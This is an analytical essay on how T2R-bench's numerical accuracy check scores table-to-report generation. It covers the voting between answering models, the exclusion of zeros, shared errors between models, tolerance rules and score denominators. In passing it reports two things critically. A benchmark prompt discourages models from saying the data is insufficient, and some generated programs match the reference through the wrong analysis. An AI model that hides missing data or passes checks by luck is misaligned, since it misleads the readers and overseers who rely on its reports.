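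Merged headers can make a program fail before it calculates anything. One T2R-bench table on rural living conditions has the heading "drinking water, unit: %" above five columns, for the whole country and four regions. By default, pandas takes only the first row as column names, so it treats the region names below as data. A merged heading in a spreadsheet keeps its text in the first cell, so pandas calls the other four columns "Unnamed". A program that looks for the eastern region's column then fails, although the table shows that 71.1% of households there have piped water. T2R-bench counts 28.9% of its tables as structurally complex. Language models also lose this structure when they receive a table as plain text. *H2Table* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the nested headers in a separate representation and improved results by an average of 22.88% on tables with four levels of headings.

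When the data is spread over several tables, the program also has to choose the right one. Hasegawa and colleagues traced 4.3% of the wrong answers to choosing the wrong table. In some datasets each year has its own table, and only the accompanying description gives the year. Combining tables can also produce wrong totals. If a second table lists each batch of returned goods, with two batches for North and none for South, a standard SQL join repeats North and drops South, so the units add up to 2,480 instead of 2,190.

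Missing values change averages without warning. South's 0 returns and North's 12 make an average of 6 per region. If the clerk had left South's cell blank, both pandas and SQL would skip it and return 12. An empty field can also have a meaning, as in the payments database that Ye used, where a fee rule with an empty field applies to every value of that field. An ordinary SQL filter for one card company leaves out such rules, so the query returns a plausible but wrong fee.

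Accuracy on that database also depended heavily on definitions that the table does not contain. With only the table structure, four models answered between 13.9% and 37.0% of the hard questions correctly. When they could look up definitions one at a time, they answered 55.1% to 77.4% correctly. Pasting the same knowledge into one long prompt helped less. Of the queries that needed all six conditions of the fee rule, at most 9% contained them with the long prompt, compared with 39% to 98% when the models could look them up. Most of the hard questions concerned fees, so the effect may be smaller or larger on other datasets. But many industrial tables have similar codes and in-house rules, and adding a long manual to the data description may not be enough.

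These problems are common in questions written by models. Hasegawa and colleagues began with 1,840 such questions, each written with a summary of the table. They discarded 49% of them, 354 because they were ambiguous and 550 because information needed to interpret the data was missing. The share may be lower for verification questions, because they wanted difficult questions and many verification questions only require one cell. But the question writer in T2R-bench has less information than theirs had.

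### How accurate the answering models are

An answering model can make more mistakes than there are errors in the report it checks. Suppose a report contains 100 numerical claims, 90 of them correct, and a single answering model is right 80% of the time. It answers wrongly for 18 of the 90 correct claims and so marks them as false. Even if it catches all 10 false claims, 18 of the 28 claims it flags are correct.

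Accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. Hasegawa and colleagues' DataGovBench uses government tables averaging 210,000 rows. In SleuthBench, models use Python to find hidden patterns and data faults, which is harder than answering most verification questions. BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow test text-to-SQL, which means translating questions into database queries. BIRD provides an expert's hint with each question, while the databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025) come from businesses and often have more than 1,000 columns. The Decoder reported recent BIRD scores in *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could try several queries before answering. They tested it on BIRD questions and on databases published after its training.

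| Benchmark | Model | Date | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTQ | GPT-5-mini, reading the table | June 2026 | 85.2% |
| WikiTQ | GPT-5-mini with the CRAFT method | June 2026 | 87.8% |
| DataGovBench, single questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | July 2026 | 53.4% |
| DataGovBench, single questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2026 | 50.2% |
| DataGovBench, single questions | GPT-5.1 | July 2026 | 48.9% |
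| SleuthBench | Average of six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 64.6% |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 | June 2026 | 80.04% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5-xhigh | June 2026 | 72.8% |
| BIRD, 796 training questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 77.3% |
| 227 questions on new databases | Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 97.4% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini, the top system | May 2026 | 90.31% |
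| Spider 2.0-Snow | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | May 2026 | 5.48% |

The text-to-SQL scores are approximate because many of the official answers are wrong. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a 498-question subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose official queries are public. When they corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. Human experts score 92.96% on BIRD, according to the benchmark's own figures.

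Models may also have memorized public questions. Memon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce between 48% and 92% of the official queries in three public collections word for word, without seeing the database structure. Its result on the new databases, the highest in the table, can't come from memorization. This suggests that the best current models answer questions on clean, well-labelled databases almost without error, and that flawed official answers explain part of the lower scores on BIRD. The DataGovBench results are a better guide to untidy spreadsheets, although the models it tested are no longer the strongest.

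T2R-bench uses three much weaker models to answer its questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, Deepseek-Coder and CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, all from 2024 or earlier. The first scored 5.48% on Spider 2.0-Snow. Finding one car's sales in a single table is far easier than those business tasks, so the model's accuracy in the check must be higher, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

### How the three models vote

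In T2R-bench, another language model applies the two-out-of-three rule. It groups the three answers by meaning, so that "24" and "24.0" count as one answer, and chooses the answer from the largest group. If there is a tie, as when all three answers differ, the model returns "Unable to Infer" and the claim stays unresolved. Answers from programs that crashed don't count.

The paper's rule requires an answer to have at least two votes, but the prompt for this step requires only that it have the most. If two programs crash and the third returns a number, the prompt allows that number even though the paper's rule excludes it.

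The prompt also treats two numbers as identical if they "round to the same value", without specifying the number of decimal places. The two possible answers for the regions' average growth, 14.78% and 15.26%, both round to 15%, so a voting model that rounds to whole numbers would count the results of two different calculations as the same answer and form a majority from them. Lin and Tang set a clearer limit by requiring two of their three models to agree to within 1%.

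Agreement is harder to reach when a question covers a whole cluster of sentences. The car dealership question asks for seven sales figures. If a model gets each figure right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right only 70% of the time ($0.95^7 \approx 0.698$). The instructions do not cover answers that agree on six figures and differ on the seventh, so the voting model has to decide whether they belong together.

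### Why an answer of zero does not count

Under another rule in the voting prompt, the voting model must return "Unable to Infer" if the winning answer is empty, "nan" (the code for a missing number), "0" or "0.0". The check can therefore never confirm a claim that a value is zero. For example, the claim that South had 0 returns is correct, but it stays unconfirmed even if all three programs find the 0 in the table.

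The rule probably exists because a zero often results from a failed search. If a program looks for "south" in lower case, it finds no rows, and pandas returns 0 as the sum. A program that handles its own errors, as the instructions require, may also return 0 when something goes wrong. Without the rule, two programs that failed in the same way could outvote a correct one.

But the rule removes real zeros along with the failures, so the check misses some false claims. If the report stated that South had 5 returns, the correct derived answer would again be 0, and the check would leave the error unresolved. Reports often include claims about accidents, defects or changes from the previous year, and the score excludes these claims when the true value is zero.

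Rounding adds to the problem. Suppose a factory has 4 defective parts in 1,000 and a program expresses this as a fraction, 0.004. Rounded to two decimals, the answer becomes 0.0, and the voting model rejects it. The same happens to any positive value below 0.005. Expressed as a percentage, the rate is 0.4 and isn't rejected, so the outcome can depend on a choice of format unrelated to the claim. A single zero among several values probably doesn't cause a rejection, because the rule applies to the whole answer.

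A program could distinguish the two kinds of zero by also returning the number of rows it found. For South's returns, it would report one matching row with the value 0, whereas a failed search would report no matching rows. SQL already makes this distinction for sums, since the sum of no rows is NULL rather than 0, but a count of no rows is still 0.

### How much agreement between models proves

Voting works well if the models make their mistakes independently. Let $p$ be the probability that one model answers correctly, and assume that two wrong answers are never the same. A correct majority forms when all three models are right or exactly two are:

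$$P(\text{correct majority}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is $0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$. The remaining 10.4% of questions stay unresolved. A wrong answer never gets a majority, so of the 90 correct claims in the earlier example, the check would confirm about 81 and reject none.

Now suppose that all three models misread the same 10% of the questions in the same way, for example by including a row with totals, and so agree on a wrong answer. On the other 90% they behave as before, so a correct majority forms on 80.6% of all questions ($0.9 \times 0.896 = 0.806$), and a wrong majority forms on 10%. The vote therefore resolves 90.6% of the questions, and about 11% of the resolved answers are wrong ($0.10 / 0.906$).

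In this calculation each model's overall accuracy has fallen to 72%. Keeping it at 80%, with better results on the questions without a shared misreading, changes little:

| Assumption | Correct majority | Wrong majority | Unresolved | Wrong among resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, each model 80% right | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Shared misreading on 10%, each model 80% right on the rest | 80.6% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
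| Shared misreading on 10%, each model 80% right overall | 86.9% | 10.0% | 3.1% | 10.3% |

A weak third model also reduces the benefit. If two models are right 80% of the time and the third only 50%, with independent errors, most of the models agree on the correct answer in 80% of cases. Either of the better models alone is right just as often, but the vote leaves the other cases unresolved instead of returning a wrong answer.

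Measurements show that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

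Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

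*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to the numerical check because it tests everyday calculations. Across 500 problems, the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.65, the highest of any pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results were less similar to those of most other models, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54. The models therefore tend to fail on the same problems, but these correlations don't show whether they give the same wrong number.

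None of these four studies had models calculate answers from tables with code, so their rates can't directly replace the 10% in the example. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong calculations are much less likely to agree by chance. But an easy misreading of a table can lead two programs to the same wrong number. If both add the totals row to the regional sales, for example, both will return 4,380.

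Disagreement is also common on hard questions. While building their benchmark, Hasegawa and colleagues had four models answer 1,840 candidate questions, and all four gave the same answer to only 114, about 6%. If each model had independently been right 80% of the time, they would have agreed on at least 41%. But text answers had to match character for character, and many of the questions were ambiguous. A check that used questions of this kind would leave many claims unresolved.

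The model that wrote the report may share the misreading, in which case the derived answer matches the false claimed value and the check confirms it. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was especially strong for models from the same company. It also underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake.

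Replacing the three old models would probably help more than adding votes. Memon and colleagues put the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 at about 2 cents per question, so three models at that price could check a report with 50 numerical claims for about $3. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, but based on Kim and colleagues' results, a larger share of those mistakes would be the same across models. A vote is least likely to catch these shared mistakes, so whoever sets up the check would still need to compare a sample of the agreed answers with the tables by hand.

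## Comparing the answers and computing the score

Once the answering models have settled on a derived answer, the check compares it with the claimed value. Requiring identical numbers would be too strict, because the program for South's growth returns 5.56%, and a report that gives 5.6% or 6% has rounded correctly. The check's designer must therefore decide how large a difference to allow, and also how to treat claims that have no derived answer. Both decisions can change a report's score even when its text stays the same.

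### How close is close enough

Exact equality is the simplest rule. It suits counts, years and values copied from a cell, provided the program compares them as numbers, not as strings. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) mentions a scorer for data-analysis tasks that treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers.

Requiring exact equality also rules out ordinary rounding. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for fact checkers at the International Energy Agency. One of the paper's example claims puts global electricity demand in 2017 at 22,200 terawatt-hours, an acceptable rounding of the 22,209 in the table.

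Jo and colleagues' AggChecker counts a claim as correct if the derived answer, rounded to any number of significant digits, equals the claimed value. South's 5.56% rounds to 5.6% or 6%, so either value would pass, but the report's 5% fails. The total of 2,190 rounds to 2,200 or 2,000, so the report's 2,160 also fails.

AggChecker's rule can accept round numbers that are far from the true value, because rounding to one significant digit can change a value by up to a third. For example, North's figure was 1,000 units in the first quarter and 1,240 in the second. If a report mistakenly gave the first-quarter figure for the second quarter, the rule would accept it because 1,240 rounds to 1,000.

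A stricter version rounds the derived answer to the same precision as the number in the text. "5%" has no decimals, so the check rounds 5.56 to 6 and rejects the claim. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses an equivalent tolerance of half a unit in the last reported decimal place, which is 0.05 for a number with one decimal. Precision is harder to determine for whole numbers, since "1,000" may be an exact count or a figure rounded to the nearest thousand.

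The check rounds only the derived answer, because rounding both numbers can hide an error. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) defines a rounded match by rounding both numbers to a set number of decimals. With no decimals, a claimed 6.4% matches a derived 5.6% because both become 6, even though the claim is wrong at the one decimal place it gives.

Values calculated from rounded numbers need a wider tolerance. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests claims in research papers, gives the example of a gain of 21.8 points, calculated as 79.1 minus 57.3. Each figure may be off by up to 0.05, so their difference may be off by up to 0.1, twice the usual tolerance. Seven claims in that study agreed with every printed number but could be confirmed or refuted only with unrounded results.

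Most automatic checks use a relative tolerance instead. With $c$ for the claimed value, $d$ for the derived answer and $\tau$ for the tolerance, a claim passes if

$$\frac{|c - d|}{|d|} \le \tau$$

Karagiannis and colleagues let the user set $\tau$, while Lin and Tang fix it at 1% for numbers in the text of a report. The claimed total of 2,160 is 30 units, or 1.37%, below 2,190, so it fails at 1%. It would pass at 2%, the tolerance used by the stricter of two graders that Zheng and Hsu tested. South's claimed growth of 5% is a tenth below the true rate and fails at both tolerances.

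A relative tolerance can reject small numbers that were rounded correctly. If the report had correctly rounded South's growth to 6%, the claim would be 8% too high and would fail. With large numbers, the same tolerance can accept real mistakes. A report that counts 215 countries in a table of 217 is off by 0.9% and passes. The tolerance is useless for checking years, because 2010 and 2024 differ by only 0.7%. When the derived answer is zero, the formula divides by zero, so *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* requires the other value to be zero too, unless the rounding allowance applies.

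A check can allow rates to differ by a fixed number of percentage points. Lin and Tang accept a difference of 2 points, but only when they check charts. Their 1% rule for numbers in the text has no exception for rates. With a 2-point tolerance, South's false 5% would pass because it is only 0.56 points too low.

A two-point tolerance is large when the rates are small. In T2R-bench's table on rural living conditions, 1.4% of households nationwide drink pond water, and the four regional shares are 0.4%, 1.6%, 2.6% and 0.0%. A report could give the national figure for any region and still pass.

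The rules give these verdicts on the growth rates and totals in the sales report. The 6% is an alternative that the report could have used for South:

| Claim | Derived answer | Exact equality | Text's own precision | 1% relative | 2 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North grew 24% | 24% | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| South grew 5% | 5.56% | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| South grew 6% | 5.56% | fail | pass | fail | pass |
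| The regions sold 2,160 units | 2,190 | fail | fail | fail | does not apply |

Rounding to the text's own precision is the only rule in the table that gets all four right, and the only one that adapts to how the sentence is written.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, gives each numerical question its own range of acceptable answers instead of using a general rule. For an answer of 105 km, anything between 103 and 107 km counts as correct. These ranges replaced an instruction to a grading model that answers must be correct to the last significant figure. This approach works because the questions are fixed. The claims in a generated report are not known in advance, so a check can at most choose a rule by type of value, such as exact equality for counts and years and agreement to the text's own precision for rates and averages.

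### Signs, units and hedges

The check has to confirm that two numbers measure the same thing before comparing them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports problems with signs, units and precision in the official grader of MultiHiertt, a benchmark of questions about financial reports. The corrected grader keeps the sign of each number and accepts a unit conversion if the financial context supports it.

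Signs are hard to compare because text often expresses them in words. If sales fell by 5%, a program may return -5 while the report has a 5 and the verb "fell". Comparing only the numbers would reject this correct claim, but ignoring the sign would also accept a report that sales rose by 5%. The check therefore has to use the direction stated in the sentence. In their chart checks, Lin and Tang treat a reversed direction as a serious error no matter how close the numbers are.

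The grader has to convert scale words and abbreviations into plain numbers. Solatorio allows a fixed list of them, such as "K" and "thousand", and accepts a claim if multiplying its number by the listed factor gives the exact reference value. Percentages are riskier, since a program may return North's growth as 0.24 instead of 24. A grader that tries both forms will accept the correct report, but also one that puts North's growth at 0.24%. Lin and Tang found wrong powers of ten among the errors when they read reports by hand, so the grader should convert using a stated unit and never search for a factor that fits.

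Adding "about" to "the regions sold 2,200 units" changes the claim by marking the number as approximate. Solatorio applies a tolerance only if the text contains a word such as "about" or "approximately". The allowed difference is then the larger of a fixed amount and a percentage of the reference value. He suggests exact equality for drug doses, rounding to one decimal for economic growth, and approximate wording within set limits for journalism. Stricter settings confirm fewer numbers, all of which would also pass under looser settings.

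Phrases such as "more than" and "almost" turn a claim into an inequality. If North sold 1,240 units, the claim "North sold more than 1,000 units" is true, but a program that compares the two numbers finds a gap of 19% and rejects it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* tests the inequality instead. It also rules out the reverse inference, because knowing that a value exceeds 1,000 does not confirm that it is 1,240.

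Some claims use words with no agreed numerical meaning. Karagiannis and colleagues discuss the claim that the solar market "expanded aggressively". Checking it requires a comparison and a threshold, and the threshold differs between industries. For another claim, that a quantity "scarcely grows", their tool calculates a value of 0.012, and a human expert decides whether "scarcely" is fair.

### Leaving the comparison to a language model

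T2R-bench uses a language model instead of a numerical tolerance to compare answers. Zhang and colleagues give the model the sentence cluster and the derived answer, and ask for a score from 0 (complete contradiction) to 1 (complete agreement). A language model can handle "fell by", "K" and "about" without a separate rule for each. But the prompt doesn't define the scores between 0 and 1, so South's 5% against 5.56% could get 0 because the numbers differ, or 0.9 because they are close.

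The prompt also has no rule for partly correct clusters. If six of the seven sales figures in the dealership sentence are right, the model might return 0.86, the share of correct figures, or 0, because the sentence as a whole is false. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) covers this case by instructing its model to refute a compound claim if any essential part is wrong. It also instructs the model to accept approximate matches, such as 4.8 for "5".

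Zhang and colleagues also tell the model to focus only on the numbers. Suppose a report swaps North's 24% growth with South's 5.56%. The sentence and the derived answer then contain the same two numbers, so a model that follows the instruction too literally will miss the swap.

Language models are good at finding the number that matters in a long answer. Zheng and Hsu tested this on an AI system's answers to 153 data-analysis tasks, 72 of which were correct. A program that took the last number in the system's output recognised only 26% of the correct answers. When the program first looked for the passage most related to the question, it recognised 86%. Zheng and Hsu then had GPT-4o-mini reread every answer the program had rejected, which raised the share to 97%. None of these methods accepted any of the 81 wrong answers.

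The test was easier than comparing a sentence cluster, because each task had one correct number. In the warehouse sentence with fourteen quantities, the grader also has to match each quantity to its date and direction. One person assigned the labels and could see the automatic verdicts, so the 97% may be slightly too high.

These results support splitting the work between a language model and ordinary code. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* uses a language model to extract each value, its unit and its relation, such as "equal to" or "greater than". Code then calculates the difference and checks whether the claim passes. The model can still extract the wrong number, but the code always gives the same verdict for the same extracted pair, and a reader can look up the tolerance.

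### The score and its denominator

Each claim now has one of three outcomes. Let $c$ be the number of confirmed claims, $f$ the number of contradicted ones and $u$ the number that stay unresolved because code failed, the models disagreed or the vote discarded a zero. A check can leave the unresolved claims out or count them as wrong:

$$\text{score without unresolved claims} = \frac{c}{c+f} \qquad\qquad \text{score over all claims} = \frac{c}{c+f+u}$$

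At a tolerance of 1%, the sales report has two confirmed claims (1,240 units and 24%), two contradicted ones (5% and 2,160 units) and one unresolved claim (0 returns). The choice of denominator alone moves the score by 10 points:

| Treatment of South's 0 returns | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2/4 | 50% |
| Counted as wrong | 2/5 | 40% |
| Confirmed, because the check accepts zeros | 3/5 | 60% |

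T2R-bench drops unresolved claims. Zhang and colleagues don't print a formula, but if every cluster has equal weight, their description amounts to

$$\text{NAC} = \frac{100}{|R|} \sum_{k \in R} s_k$$

where $R$ is the set of clusters with a derived answer and $s_k$ is the language model's score for cluster $k$. With equal weights, fourteen correct quantities in one sentence count for no more than a single wrong total in another.

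Lin and Tang define their numerical score as the share of verified claims, multiplied by 100. Taken literally, this definition counts an unresolved claim as wrong. A score of 60 therefore means different things in the two benchmarks, even before accounting for their tolerances.

Their rule for verifying a claim is also ambiguous. It requires that "at least two of three models agree within a 1% tolerance margin", but doesn't specify whether they have to agree with the claimed value or with each other. Suppose the claimed value is 1,000, two models return 992 and 1,009, and the third fails. Both answers are within 1% of the claimed value, so the claim passes under the first reading. But they differ from each other by 1.7%, so the claim is unresolved under the second.

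The second reading also needs a comparison with the report's number, because two models can agree on 2,190 while the report has 2,160. Lin and Tang call the claimed values "target answers", which fits the first reading better. Under that reading, the score can't distinguish a wrong number in the report from a failure of the answering models.

#### Why dropping claims can mislead

Leaving out unresolved claims would be harmless if they were a random sample. They aren't, since a cell lookup rarely fails, while a calculation across several tables often does. Consider two systems that each write 100 numerical claims. The first copies all its numbers from cells and gets 90 right. The second copies 50, of which 45 are right, and calculates 50 more, of which only 25 are right. If the answering models can resolve the copied numbers but none of the calculated ones, the results are:

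| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really correct | 90% | 70% |
| Score without unresolved claims | 90% | 90% |
| Score over all claims | 90% | 45% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |

Coverage is the share of claims that the check resolved, $(c+f)/(c+f+u)$. It shows that the check did not resolve half of the second system's numbers, even though the two systems look equally accurate when unresolved claims are left out. The score over all claims equals the score without unresolved claims multiplied by the coverage (90% of 50% is 45%), so publishing two of the three figures is enough.

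Counting unresolved claims as wrong isn't fair either. It gives the second system 45% when 70% of its numbers are correct, and it penalises a report for the weaknesses of the answering models. If the check made no mistakes on the claims it resolved, the true share of correct numbers lies between the score that counts all unresolved claims as wrong and the score that counts them all as right. That range is 45% to 95% for the second system and 40% to 60% for the sales report.

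Two systems that write the same mix of copied and calculated numbers will have about the same coverage, even if one is far worse at the calculations that the check drops. Separate scores for copied and calculated numbers would at least show how few of the calculated numbers the check tested. The main results table in T2R-bench gives neither coverage nor separate scores.

Dropping items causes less bias when every system loses the same ones. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* excluded 377 questions whose answers nobody could determine reliably from the source documents, and kept 8,495. The benchmark was fixed, so removing those questions changed the test equally for every system. In a report benchmark, each system writes its own claims, so the excluded claims differ between systems.

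*From Prose to Properties* keeps every claim in the denominator, including those without a test, and reports why the tests were missing. Of the 189 claims without a test, 123 needed another method of verification, 49 had an unclear meaning, 16 lacked usable evidence, and one depended on a test that the researchers had not run. A similar list for a report check would separate claims that no table could settle from those that failed because of a programming error.

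No choice of denominator rewards a report for including more numbers. A system that writes one easy, correct figure per report scores 100% with full coverage, so the score should also appear with the number of claims checked.

### Matching numbers from the wrong analysis

A program can return the expected number without doing the calculation the question asked for. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) measured how often this happens in an engineering task.

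Wu and colleagues asked language models to write Python programs that simulate electricity grids, with one number as the answer to each task. A typical task is to disconnect a line and find the lowest voltage in the network. For decimal answers, the relative tolerance was 1% and the absolute tolerance was 0.001. They then reran a sample of the programs that had passed and recorded which network, modifications, calculation method and result column each one used. Two power-systems engineers independently reviewed the suspicious cases, and the team examined the rest.

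The clearest comparison covers 170 pairs of programs. In each pair, the same model wrote both programs for the same task, and both answers matched the reference. One program came from a baseline that returned error messages to the model to help it repair its code. The other came from a fuller method that also supplied relevant documentation. The requested analysis was performed by 65.9% of the baseline programs and 87.6% of those from the fuller method. In a broader sample of the fuller method's output from open models, an estimated 18.5% of the numbers that matched the reference came from the wrong analysis. The estimate was 45% for the smallest models and about 15% for the strongest group.

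Some programs analysed the wrong network or left out a change that the task required. Others read the wrong column. In one example, the task called for DC power flow, a simplified calculation. The program requested it with a setting that the software silently ignores, so the software ran the full AC calculation instead. The result can still fall within the tolerance.

A wrong answer can easily pass as correct when different tasks have similar answers. In two of the sample tasks, the lowest voltage is 0.9861 in a grid with 200 nodes and 0.9820 in an unrelated grid with 1,354 nodes. They differ by only 0.4%, so each would pass as the answer to the other task.

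Wu and colleagues made the tolerance ten times stricter, which removed about 40% of the matches from wrong analyses in the broader sample and fewer than 2% of the sound matches. An estimated 12% of the remaining matches still came from the wrong analysis. The original tolerance had rarely rejected good work. The engineers examined 100 rejected answers and found that 89 were real errors and eight were correct results in an unsuitable form.

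#### How far this applies to tables

Database queries can also return matching answers by luck. *SpotIt* (2025) searches for data on which two queries would give different results. In one of its examples, the official query and a model's query both return 2 on BIRD's test database, but they are not equivalent, because the table allows the same id to appear more than once. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked a required instruction to remove duplicates and passed because the data happened to contain none. Small counts coincide especially often. In the sales table, one region sold more than 1,000 units in the second quarter and one region had returns, so a program that counts one instead of the other still gets the right answer.

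However, the rate of almost one in five does not apply to report checks. The grid tasks involve several steps of simulation, and many of their answers are voltages close to 1. Most verification questions about a table are simpler, and a wrong cell usually contains a clearly different number. The simulation study also tested single programs, whereas a report check requires two of three programs to agree. This makes a lucky match less likely, but doesn't help when the programs share a misreading.

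Wu and colleagues compared each answer with a trusted reference, so a matching number was acceptable even if the analysis behind it was not. A report check has no such reference. If a wrong program happens to return the true value, a correct claim passes and no harm is done. The danger is that a wrong program returns a false value that matches a false claim, and the claim passes.

Tightening the tolerance is also less useful for reports, because writers round. South's growth of 5.56%, reported as 5.6%, is off by about 0.7%, so it passes at a tolerance of 1% but would fail at 0.1%. A strict comparison is only possible for numbers that the text gives in full, such as a total of 2,190 units, and a percentage without decimals has far fewer digits to compare.

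## What the scores show and how far they have been validated

So far, researchers have used NAC mainly to rank language models by the accuracy of their reports. The studies that support it compare overall scores with human ratings, but don't test how often the check is right about an individual number.

### The 2025 results

Most published NAC scores come from T2R-bench itself, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models than the 25 it ranks, so the scores are now out of date.

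The benchmark has 457 tables, 252 in Chinese and 205 in English, from sources such as statistics offices, city data portals and trade associations. GPT-4o proposed three assignments for each table, and human annotators kept about two on average. Each of the 910 remaining assignments required the models to write a report of at least 1,000 words, for example on how efficiently warehouse staff handled deliveries. These assignments are called "questions" in the benchmark, but they are unrelated to the verification questions generated later during the check.

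NAC is one of three equally weighted criteria in a model's average score. The second, information coverage, measures how closely the report's sentences match a list of key points approved by annotators. For the third, general quality, a language model rates the report on points such as logical coherence and human-like style.

On NAC alone, the 25 models scored between 34.09 and 53.51 out of 100. These are seven of them:

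| Model | Overall NAC | Single tables | Several tables | Complex tables | Very large tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.51 | 74.58 | 57.64 | 53.39 | 28.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.01 | 73.21 | 58.24 | 51.24 | 29.35 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 51.59 | 69.41 | 60.94 | 47.98 | 28.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.47 | 68.58 | 55.64 | 52.25 | 29.43 |
| GPT-4o | 49.35 | 73.35 | 54.10 | 42.27 | 27.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.62 | 62.18 | 54.28 | 47.64 | 26.39 |
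| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.09 | 49.26 | 38.84 | 36.01 | 12.25 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the highest overall score here, but Zhang and colleagues name Qwen3-32B as the best model on NAC in the text of their paper. The two are half a point apart, and Qwen3-32B is ahead on two of the four table types. The paper gives no margins of error, so it is safest to treat the two as tied. Changing the table format has a larger effect than this gap. DeepSeek-R1's average over the three criteria fell from 62.71 to 58.12 when it received the tables in JSON instead of Markdown.

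The overall NAC is the unweighted average of the scores for the four table types. The 38 very large tables therefore determine a quarter of the score, although they make up only 8.3% of the collection. If every table counted equally and belonged to only one type, DeepSeek-R1 would score about 61 instead of 53.51.

### Tables that did not fit into the prompt

All 25 models did worst on the very large tables, but these scores partly reflect missing input. Zhang and colleagues put each table into the prompt as text and cut off whatever exceeded the model's limit, which is counted in tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Tables in this group average 12 million cells, so even at one token per cell, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only about 1% of a table that size.

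The answering models run their code on the complete file, so the check rejects a total that covers only the rows the writing model received. This is correct, because a reader would assume the number was the total for the whole table. But the rejection is weak evidence of how well the writing model can calculate.

The prompt also discouraged models from pointing out the gap by instructing them to change the angle of their analysis if data was incomplete, "rather than mentioning 'insufficient data.'"

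Scores for two versions of Doubao-Pro, one with an input limit of 128,000 tokens and one with 32,000, give an idea of how much the limit matters. The version with the higher limit scored 3.18 points more on single tables (65.01 against 61.83) and 8.27 points more on very large ones (24.94 against 16.67). The two versions may differ in other ways, but truncation would produce a larger gap on the larger tables, as seen here.

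Truncation can't explain all the low scores. On single tables, where it should matter least, the best model scored only 74.58. Some of the missing 25 points come from wrong numbers in the reports and some probably come from mistakes by the answering models, but the score doesn't separate the two.

### Newer results

*Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (Lin, Liu and Tang, October 2026) reported a large improvement on T2R-bench. Before writing, its system, ComInsight, fills in query templates for simple statistics, such as maximums, group totals and trends, and runs them on the tables. It then discards uninteresting results and links related ones. GPT-5.5 combines the linked results into conclusions and writes the report.

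ComInsight's NAC was 26.48 points higher than that of GPT-5.5 alone. Information coverage rose from 49.75 to 73.73, and the average of the three criteria from 64.61 to 83.5. Given these figures and the maximum of 100 on each criterion, ComInsight must have scored at least 76.8 on NAC and GPT-5.5 alone at least 50.3. Lin and colleagues used 150 of the 457 tables to train and adjust their system and left them out of the test, so the results cover fewer tables than the 2025 scores.

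Plain GPT-5.5 averages 64.61, less than two points above DeepSeek-R1's 62.71, although it is a much newer model. The small gap is less surprising if the benchmark still cuts off long tables, because even a better model can't use rows missing from its input. ComInsight's queries run in a database without this limit, so part of its gain may come from using all the data. Separate scores for each table type would show how large that part is.

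The gain may also come partly from how well ComInsight suits the check. It takes its facts from short queries, so the verification questions about those facts can also be answered with short queries. The answering models should make fewer mistakes on these questions than on questions about the more varied claims of a model that writes freely.

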